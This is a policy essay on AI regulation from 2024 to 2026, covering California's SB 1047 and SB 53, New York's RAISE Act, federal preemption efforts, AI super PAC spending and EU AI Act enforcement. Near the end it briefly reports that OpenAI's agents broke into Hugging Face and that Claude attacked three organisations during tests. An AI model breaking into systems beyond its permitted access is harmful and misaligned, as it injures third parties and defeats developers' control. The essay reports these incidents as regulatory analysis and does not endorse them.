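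The early versions also created a Frontier Model Division in the state government. It would have reviewed developers' annual certification reports and published summaries of its findings, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Vetoed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. It could also have charged developers fees to cover its costs. This would have given it its own income and a regular supply of information, which most AI advisory bodies lack.

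In July, Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener made several changes, including removing the Division. The company argued that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked, so the state should punish developers for catastrophes rather than prescribe methods in advance. On 15 August, Wiener removed the Division and criminal penalties for false certification from the bill. The European Audiovisual Observatory attributes the amendments to industry advice.

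The final bill kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models within the existing Government Operations Agency. The governor would have appointed five members, including one from the AI industry, one from the open-source community and one AI safety expert, and legislative leaders would have chosen the other four. The board would have approved the agency's rules on which models the law covered and how auditors should examine them. The attorney general had always been the enforcer, so Wiener's office said the change mattered little. But a division that read every developer's reports would have built up knowledge that prosecutors don't have.

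Dario Amodei of Anthropic then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it.

### Why the governor vetoed the bill

Jason Kwon of OpenAI argued that frontier models raise national security questions that the federal government should handle, and that the bill would drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener replied that Congress had done nothing, and that the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever its offices were. His second point is a good answer to the threat to leave, because a company that moved to Texas would still have been covered unless it also gave up its Californian customers.

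Investors such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz worried most about open models. A developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers, and might stop publishing models if it could be liable for what strangers did with them. Small companies and universities that build on those models would lose the most. Wiener partly addressed this concern by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control and making anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model responsible for the result.

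The computer scientist Andrew Ng objected more broadly that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the general technology. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can power a blender or a guided bomb, and nobody asks the motor's maker to guarantee that it will never be used in a bomb. The comparison is weaker for a model that can plan and carry out an attack with little help.

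Eight Democratic members of Congress from California also asked Newsom to veto the bill. They thought it focused too much on hypothetical catastrophes and relied on safety tests that federal standards bodies had not yet developed. One of them, Ro Khanna, defended the federal testers' right to publish two years later, so he did not oppose all AI oversight.

California's SB 1047 passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he noted that the state had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He mainly argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

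This criticism is reasonable, but it supports a broader law, and Newsom was rejecting even a narrow one. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, noted that the bill mostly required developers to have a safety policy, tell the state what it was and follow it. A year later Newsom signed a law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so his objection to judging models by their size was probably not decisive.

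The defeat of SB 1047 comes closer to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture than the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment does. Companies openly wanted a weaker law, and legislators removed the proposed Frontier Model Division from the bill after one company asked them to. It is harder to show that company pressure caused the veto, because Newsom also heard from academics and members of his own party who disliked the bill. A governor can also care about his state's largest industry without being captured by it.

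### Disclosure without a new regulator

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047, and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Their June 2025 report favoured transparency, the reporting of dangerous incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, largely on the report. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

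SB 53 requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must report serious incidents, such as a developer losing control of a model that then injures someone, to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

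SB 53 leaves out the Board of Frontier Models. It also leaves out a requirement, included in an earlier draft, that developers hire outside auditors from 2030. The Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with events like earthquakes and wildfires, receives the incident reports and must publish anonymised summaries from 2027. The law does not require it to test models or assess the quality of companies' safety plans. Developers accepted SB 53 more readily than SB 1047, and Anthropic endorsed it.

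SB 53 still gives the state more power than voluntary arrangements do, because a company that publishes a safety plan and then ignores it has broken the law. A company that hides a serious accident risks a penalty and exposure by a whistleblower. A fine of $1 million will hardly worry a company with billions in revenue, so bad publicity may be the stronger deterrent.

### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, written by Assemblymember Alex Bores, a former computer engineer, and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. Like SB 1047, the bill would have forbidden large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

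Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it early in 2026. The amendments replaced much of the text with wording close to California's SB 53, removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the penalties by 90%. They kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than SB 53's and added an office that was not in the original bill.

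| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight body | New nine-member board | Existing emergency office | Existing state offices | New office in the financial regulator |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risks | Yes | No | Yes | No |
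| Highest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, 30 percent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The new office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's banks and insurers. It can make rules, charge large developers for its costs and require them to identify their owners, and must report publicly every year. In these respects it resembles the Frontier Model Division that California dropped. The department is used to examining large, reluctant companies but has little experience with AI models. The office cannot block the release of a model, so its influence will depend on whom it hires and how much developers tell it.

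Hochul's amendments therefore weakened the rules but strengthened the office that oversees them. This may be better than it looks, because an office that can write rules can adapt to new dangers without waiting for another bill. However, it also lets opponents concentrate their efforts on one office. AI Law Tracker lists the law's effective date as 1 January 2027.

### The ban that Congress rejected

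In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that contained a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws regulating AI. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate's commerce committee, rewrote the ban so that states would have to stop enforcing their AI laws to get federal broadband money. He did this partly because Senate rules restrict what a budget bill can contain.

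Many of the objectors were Republicans. Forty attorneys general from both parties opposed the House version, and 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas wrote to Senate leaders that the ban would take away the states' power to protect their citizens. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the House bill, said she had not known the ban was in it and would have voted no. Online child safety groups also objected, as did musicians who feared losing a Tennessee law against AI imitations of their voices.

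Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, briefly agreed with Cruz on a five-year version of the ban that exempted laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. But it exempted those laws only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and Blackburn withdrew her support. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Cruz voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

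Most members of this coalition wanted to keep laws on deepfakes, children and artists, or disliked federal interference in general. Few were defending oversight of frontier models. SB 53 and the RAISE Act benefited because Cruz's ban was broad enough to draw these opponents. A narrower ban covering only frontier developers would face fewer opponents, and later federal proposals have moved in that direction.

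### The case for one national rule

A single federal rule would have advantages. A developer trains one model for the whole country and cannot easily build a separate version for each state. If state rules differ, the strictest large state may in practice set the terms for everybody, including people who cannot vote there. Legislators introduced AI bills in all 50 states in 2025, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Many never became law, but complying with those that did costs money, which is hardest on start-ups.

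The federal government also has the intelligence agencies, weapons laboratories and classified networks that some tests need. Without them, a New York state office cannot easily check whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon.

The argument about small companies applies better to Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination than to California's SB 53 or New York's amended RAISE Act. SB 53 and the RAISE Act place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and New York copied much of California's wording, which reduced the conflict between the two. Justice Department lawyers describe the Colorado law as placing duties on both the developers and the users of software for decisions such as hiring, mortgage lending and student admissions, so it reaches many ordinary businesses.

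The main objection to the proposed 2025 ban on state AI laws was that Congress offered no federal rule to replace them. Congress bars states from setting their own aircraft safety standards, but a federal agency certifies the aircraft. For up to ten years, Cruz's ban would have left AI developers with no legal duty to report dangerous incidents. Supporters said the ban would give Congress time to write a national law, but it would also have given the companies less reason to want one.

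The draft bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026 came closer to a fair exchange of state authority for federal rules. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and, for three years, stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Whether such an exchange is fair still depends on how good the federal rules are. When federal agencies overrode state mortgage laws in the early 2000s, borrowers lost protections that the federal rules did not fully replace.

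### The order of December 2025 and the courts

Republican leaders tried again in late 2025 to put a ban on state AI laws into the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December Trump pursued the same aim without Congress by signing an executive order. It required the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026. States with laws on that list could lose access to some of the remaining money from a $42 billion broadband programme, and other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their own grants.

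The order also told Trump's advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety. This exception may have been meant to win over some of the Republicans who had defeated the ban in July. In the resulting framework, published in March 2026, the White House urged Congress not to create a new federal body to make rules for AI.

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the task force had to persuade judges that a state law violated the Constitution or conflicted with existing federal law. The order's first suggested argument was that state AI laws interfere with commerce between states. In 2023, the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states. Under that ruling, large effects in other states are not enough to make a state law unconstitutional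 on this ground.

The task force began with Colorado. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes that the state's statute was the only state AI law that Trump's order singled out. Musk's xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined its challenge on 24 April. PPC Land (2026) describes this as the first time the federal government had directly joined a lawsuit against a state AI law. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the department argued that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by compelling and authorising discrimination. The statute exempts algorithms that promote diversity or make up for past discrimination, which the department treated as unfair to everyone else.

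According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, Colorado's attorney general soon agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court decided whether to block it, and xAI agreed not to ask for that decision until the state finished its detailed rules. The law was due to take effect on 30 June, but AI Law Tracker now lists its start date as 1 January 2027, which suggests that a lawsuit can delay a state law before any judge has found it unlawful.

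xAI fared worse in a private suit in Minnesota, where it challenged a ban on software that creates fake nude images of real people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. A federal judge refused to block the ban on 4 September and found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explains that the judge relied mainly on xAI's delay of almost three months after the law passed and on the lack of irreparable harm. The ruling therefore does little to settle whether states may regulate AI in general. The company has appealed.

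Neither law created a body to oversee frontier developers. A challenge to SB 53 or the RAISE Act would need different arguments, perhaps that requiring companies to publish safety plans compels speech. Trump's threats have not stopped the states so far. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that by June 2026 states were increasingly passing AI laws despite it.

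### Leading the Future and Alex Bores

Opponents of state laws had also turned to elections. In August 2025, less than two months after the Senate removed the ban, a group of AI investors launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not donate to candidates). Moore (2025) reported in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* that the network had gathered $100 million and aimed to defeat candidates who favoured stricter regulation.

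Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $25 million to a network of AI super PACs, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). The network wants light regulation and a single national standard. It has separate arms for supporting Democrats and Republicans, so it can have allies in office whichever party wins.

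Its founders copied the cryptocurrency industry's approach. In 2024 a crypto network called Fairshake spent heavily against critics in Congress and claimed credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat. Such spending can work without defeating every opponent, by making other politicians afraid of becoming the next target.

Leading the Future chose Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan, as its first big target. Newsday reported that his AI legislation had angered the group. Bores warned that the attacks would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI. Many of the advertisements attacked him on subjects other than AI, such as his earlier work for the data company Palantir, which had contracts with immigration authorities. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was one of the network's early supporters.

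Groups that favour stronger safeguards spent even more on his side. The largest, Public First, is a network led by two former members of Congress, one from each party. Its donors include Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million, and Anthropic has given millions to a nonprofit associated with it. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. That condition may have had a limited effect, because using the gift to pay for other work frees more of the group's remaining donations for campaigns.

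By Sataua's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. AINauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* counts $19.26 million from committees with ties to Anthropic. Total outside spending passed $40 million, making the race the most expensive House primary of the year.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June 2026, by 35.0 percent to 39.1 percent. Lasher, also a state legislator, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and campaigned on AI safety. He had the support of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and of a super PAC that was backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg and spent $10 million, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.

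Bores, the candidate Leading the Future had attacked, lost, but the district's position on AI did not change. It is unclear how many votes he lost because of the attacks. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) observes that he became nationally known as the network's top target, so some of the money may have helped him. The result also disappointed the pro-safety donors. Adam Kovacevich, who leads a technology industry group, told Fortune (2026) that they had wanted to be able to say "they elected a vocal AI regulation champion".

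The deterrent effect is even harder to measure, because a legislator who quietly drops an AI bill leaves little trace. Legislators could see the consequences of offending Leading the Future, but they could also see that a safety advocate had attracted twice as much money as his attackers spent.

### The elections of November 2026

After the primary, the industry's committees became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Helping a candidate who is sure to win earns goodwill and makes a committee's record look better. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*,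 describes the same method behind Fairshake's claim to have backed the winner in 92 percent of its races.

The industry lost the competitive race it spent the most on. Two pro-industry super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. On the same day, voters voted against the industry's position on 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres.

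Democrats took both chambers of Congress in the midterms (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*), which makes it difficult to say how much AI mattered. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Tomorrow Together, a committee that supports AI regulation, won all six races it entered. It also cites a poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But more voters named other problems, such as corruption and the cost of living, and Hiscott and Hendrycks say AI's effect on the results is unclear. Their caution is more credible because they work for the Center for AI Safety, which supports regulation.

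In individual races, party seems to have mattered more than either side's AI money. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won even though Public First spent more than three times as much on his Republican opponent. In Nebraska, Public First supported Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator who kept his seat in a difficult year for his party.

The totals depend on which committees one counts. Sataua gives $79 million for all AI super PACs in House and Senate races. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) gives $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that favour safeguards or oppose the industry. The supporters of regulation therefore spent more on these elections, though part of their money came from an AI company with interests of its own. Spending on candidates is only part of the effort. Campaign Legal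 Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors.

Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The money had not visibly frightened politicians away from regulation. The RAISE Act is still law, and candidates in both parties learned that criticising the industry could win votes.

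### Federal bills that would leave state laws in place

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals for a federal AI regulator that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. Each would place the regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

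The bills differ in how much they demand of developers. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. She clearly changed position by dropping the override in her June draft. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model, the kind of licensing Trump's June 2026 order ruled out.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to begin, a long time at the current pace of AI development.

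A federal minimum that states may exceed would answer the complaint that Congress wanted to remove state rules without replacing them. It would not give companies the single rulebook they asked for, so they would have less reason to support it. A compromise may be possible if, for example, states accepted the federal regulator's test results but kept their own reporting rules. Placing the regulator in the Commerce Department would also expose it to the kind of interference CAISI has suffered there, unless the law protected its leaders and its right to publish.

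None of the three is likely to become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Senate Republicans can still block most bills, and Trump can veto what passes. New York's office is therefore likely to start work well before any new federal regulator.

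## The European Union's AI Act and the bodies that enforce it, 2021 to 2026

The European Union already has the kind of regulator that the American bills propose. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, examine their models and fine companies that break the rules. These powers come from the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021 and which became law in 2024. Before the Act became law, national governments excluded military and national security uses from it, and three of them tried to replace its duties for general-purpose models with self-regulation. In 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's other rules.

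### Who enforces the Act

The Act bans a few practices, such as AI that manipulates people in harmful ways. It sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. During the negotiations, the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, added a chapter on general-purpose models (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025).

The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces that chapter. National authorities supervise most other AI systems. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises both, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel cannot give orders, but it can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Office then decides whether to investigate.

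This structure took shape slowly. The Commission announced the panel's members only around the start of June 2026, as ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) shows. National governments were even slower. They had until August 2025 to name a single contact point for enforcement, but only eight of the 27 had told the Commission of one by March 2026, according to 高's article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

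The AI Office is not independent of the Commission's political leaders, who also negotiate trade with the United States, so a decision to fine an American developer is partly a foreign policy decision.

### The national security exclusion

The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", as ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022) records. ECNL, a group that defends civil society organisations, wanted the law to define this exclusion more clearly. Governments instead widened it to cover national security in the Council's drafts from late 2021, under Slovenia's presidency.

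France pushed hardest for this exclusion. French diplomats treated it as non-negotiable in late 2022, with support from several other governments, according to Council records that the journalists' group Investigate Europe published in January 2025. Parliament's version of the law, adopted in June 2023, excluded only military uses, but its negotiators gave way in the final talks. Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, traces the present wording to those talks.

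Article 2(3), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces, excludes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as someone sells, deploys or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whether that someone is an army, a spy agency or a private company, and whether or not anyone has modified the system. Because the exclusion depends on purpose, the Act can apply to one use of a product but not another.

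Suppose a city's police force wants to use a company's software to recognise faces in live video from the main railway station. The Act generally forbids police to use such software in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing an imminent terrorist attack. Even for those purposes, national law must permit the practice, and a judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use.

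The defence ministry then buys the same software and points its cameras at the street outside its headquarters to look for foreign agents. If it uses the software only for that, none of the Act's rules apply, even to a private security firm that runs the cameras for the ministry. But if the ministry lends the system to the police to look for shoplifters, the Act covers that use. The ministry must still follow national law and human rights treaties in both cases, though these may contain little about AI.

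Verfassungsblog points out that national security, which the Act exempts, is difficult to separate from public security, which it covers. For example, an interior ministry might scan protesters' faces and call it national security, while the protesters call it ordinary policing. The government that wants the exemption will usually be the first to choose the label, and a court may not examine that choice until years later.

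Supporters of the exclusion rely on Article 4(2) of the EU's founding treaty, which says that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), part of the Act's explanation of its purpose, cites that article and adds that international law governs military activity. The argument is serious because the EU has only the powers that its members have given it, and national parliaments and courts are better placed than the Commission to supervise a country's spies.

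The treaty does not clearly justify such a broad exclusion from the Act. In October 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that EU law still applied when governments made telephone companies keep or hand over customers' data for national security. A Verfassungsblog article describes a tension between such rulings and the Act, and the court could still narrow the exclusion. The treaty probably protects a spy agency's own work better than it protects the company that sells the agency its software. The treaty leaves oversight of the excluded uses to national governments, but nothing in the Act requires them to carry it out.

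### The push for self-regulation in 2023

The fight over general-purpose models came later, because the Commission had written its proposal before ChatGPT appeared. In June 2023 Parliament voted for binding duties on the developers of such models. Talks with the Council were well advanced by 10 November. At a meeting that day, French, German and Italian officials objected to any binding rules for the models themselves, and the meeting ended early.

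Later that month the three governments circulated a paper that proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish a description of each model's abilities and limits, and would face no penalties at first. The governments argued that the danger lies in how people apply AI, not in the technology, the same argument Andrew Ng made against California's SB 1047 the next year. They also feared that Europe's few developers, which were much smaller than their American rivals, could not afford to comply.

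This plan's weakness was that it left most legal duties to the businesses that build products on a model. Only the developer can thoroughly check whether a model would help someone make a weapon. A small company that adds a chatbot to its website cannot look inside the model and has no practical way to find out.

Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that spring, was the best-known opponent of binding rules. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the law should regulate products rather than models. Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder, and he lobbied his former colleagues. The German developer Aleph Alpha took a similar position. President Macron wanted a French AI champion anyway, so it is hard to say how far Mistral changed the government's position.

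American companies had started lobbying earlier. In a 2022 paper that Time obtained the following year, OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, then withdrew the threat within days. In February 2024, weeks after governments had approved the final text, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a 15 million euro investment. Some members of Parliament felt misled, because Mistral's supporters had presented weaker rules as a way to protect Europe from dependence on American companies. The deal does not show that Mistral had been speaking for Microsoft, and a single episode is weaker evidence of corporate influence than studies that code many cases.

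Under the compromise that negotiators reached on 8 December 2023, all developers of general-purpose models have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses "systemic risk". Probably only GPT-4 and perhaps one or two other models had crossed that threshold at the time. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also evaluate them, protect them from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

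The three governments therefore lost on their main demand, because the duties are binding and carry fines. They did get a code, which became the usual way for developers to show they had met those duties. Much of what the law would require in practice depended on the code's contents.

### The code of practice

Independent experts wrote the code, with comments from about a thousand participants. Yoshua Bengio helped lead the work on safety. The experts published drafts in November and December 2024 and in March 2025, and the final version in July 2025. Model developers also had separate workshops with the experts, which gave the companies better access than most other participants.

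Over successive drafts, the code became narrower on the risks developers must assess but firmer on outside testing, so the companies' access did not simply weaken it. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers should assess. The third moved it to a list of risks they might consider, and the final version names only four that every signatory must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first draft also called for independent assessment where appropriate, without specifying when that was. The final version requires it for models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator.

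Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the AI Act's code of practice, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign any of it, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. A company that refuses is still subject to the law but has to prove its compliance another way.

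### The Digital Omnibus

The opponents' greatest success was postponing the rules for high-risk systems. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause that would also cover general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, ruled out any pause the next day. On 19 November the Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed a pause for high-risk systems.

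Under that plan, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains, the high-risk rules would have started once the technical standards and other support were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest for most uses. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that they had hoped to agree in April 2026 but could not settle how the Act should treat AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June, and the Council approved it soon after. The text took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of the postponed rules would have started.

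| Rules | Old start date | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products with their own safety laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks from AI generators already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Fines for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the Act's requirements as well as its dates. It took machinery out of the Act's main regime and required the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the separate law on machines. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, only to take measures that support such learning. But the regulation also banned AI systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of real people without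 their consent, from 2 December 2026. It also strengthened the AI Office by giving it sole oversight of most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

### American pressure

The US government had objected to the EU's digital rules throughout 2025. At the Paris AI summit, Vice President Vance warned foreign governments against tightening their rules on American technology companies. In April the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the code of practice. On 24 November, five days after the Commission published the Omnibus, Commerce Secretary Lutnick told European ministers in Brussels that lower steel tariffs depended on changes to their digital rules.

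This pressure may have made the Commission more willing to delay, but it does not explain well why the Commission chose these rules to postpone. The postponed duties fall on thousands of businesses that make or use high-risk systems, many of them European, while the rules for the most advanced models, which mainly affect American companies, started on time. Complaints from European industry explain the choice better. Washington could still hope that the Commission would not enforce the rules it had kept.

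### Whether the delay was justified

The Commission's best argument was that companies could not yet know what the law required of them. For example, the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and technical standards are meant to define that in terms an engineer can test. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver the standards by April 2025. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026, after the high-risk rules had been due to start.

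There were good reasons for some delay. Without standards, a careful company might have paid for one set of procedures and then had to replace it, and a small company might have kept a useful product off the market. The regulation also cites the late creation of national authorities, which companies could not control.

They are less convincing as an account of who was at fault. National governments were late in setting up their authorities, then cited the delay as a reason to postpone the rules those authorities would enforce. Industry experts do much of the work on the standards committees, and some of them would have had a reason to work slowly if the rules took effect only once the standards were ready. Parliament and the Council were right to insist on fixed dates.

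The delay will also exempt some products permanently. A high-risk system that is on the market before the rules start can generally stay there without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. The regulation confirms that companies can sell new units of the same model under this exemption. A company that launches a program in November 2027 to screen job applicants may be able to sell it for years without the checks that a rival must carry out on a program launched a month later.

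Some critics wanted the EU to go much further. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they delayed what she considers excessive demands on high-risk systems but did not remove them. If she is right, the same dispute will return as December 2027 approaches, and the EU will find it harder to refuse a second delay after granting the first.

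### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office could begin to use the powers that the Omnibus had not changed. It can require documents, get access to models for testing and order a developer to reduce a risk. In extreme cases the Commission can take a model off the market. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a large developer, that is far more than the $1 million per violation California can seek under SB 53.

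The Office has new products to supervise but does not yet have enough staff to do so. Soares reports that it had 145 staff in July, with 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more, if the 2027 budget allows. Lawfare reports that Pour Demain, a think tank that wants strict enforcement, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. Under the Omnibus, the Commission should give the Office adequate resources, but the normal budget process determines the amount.

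The first serious case under the AI Act arose before the EU's enforcement powers took effect. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September Regnier said that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. In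 October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By early December, the Office had asked questions but had not announced a fine or ordered a developer to make changes. The requests show that it has been active, and four months is a short time for a regulator that must be ready to defend its decisions in court.

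The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the two incidents, since both happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the companies might still have broken their duty to assess risks. The exemption was meant to let laboratories experiment without asking permission. If it also covers a test that breaks into another company's computers, the AI Office will have little power over some of the most dangerous things a developer can do before releasing a model.

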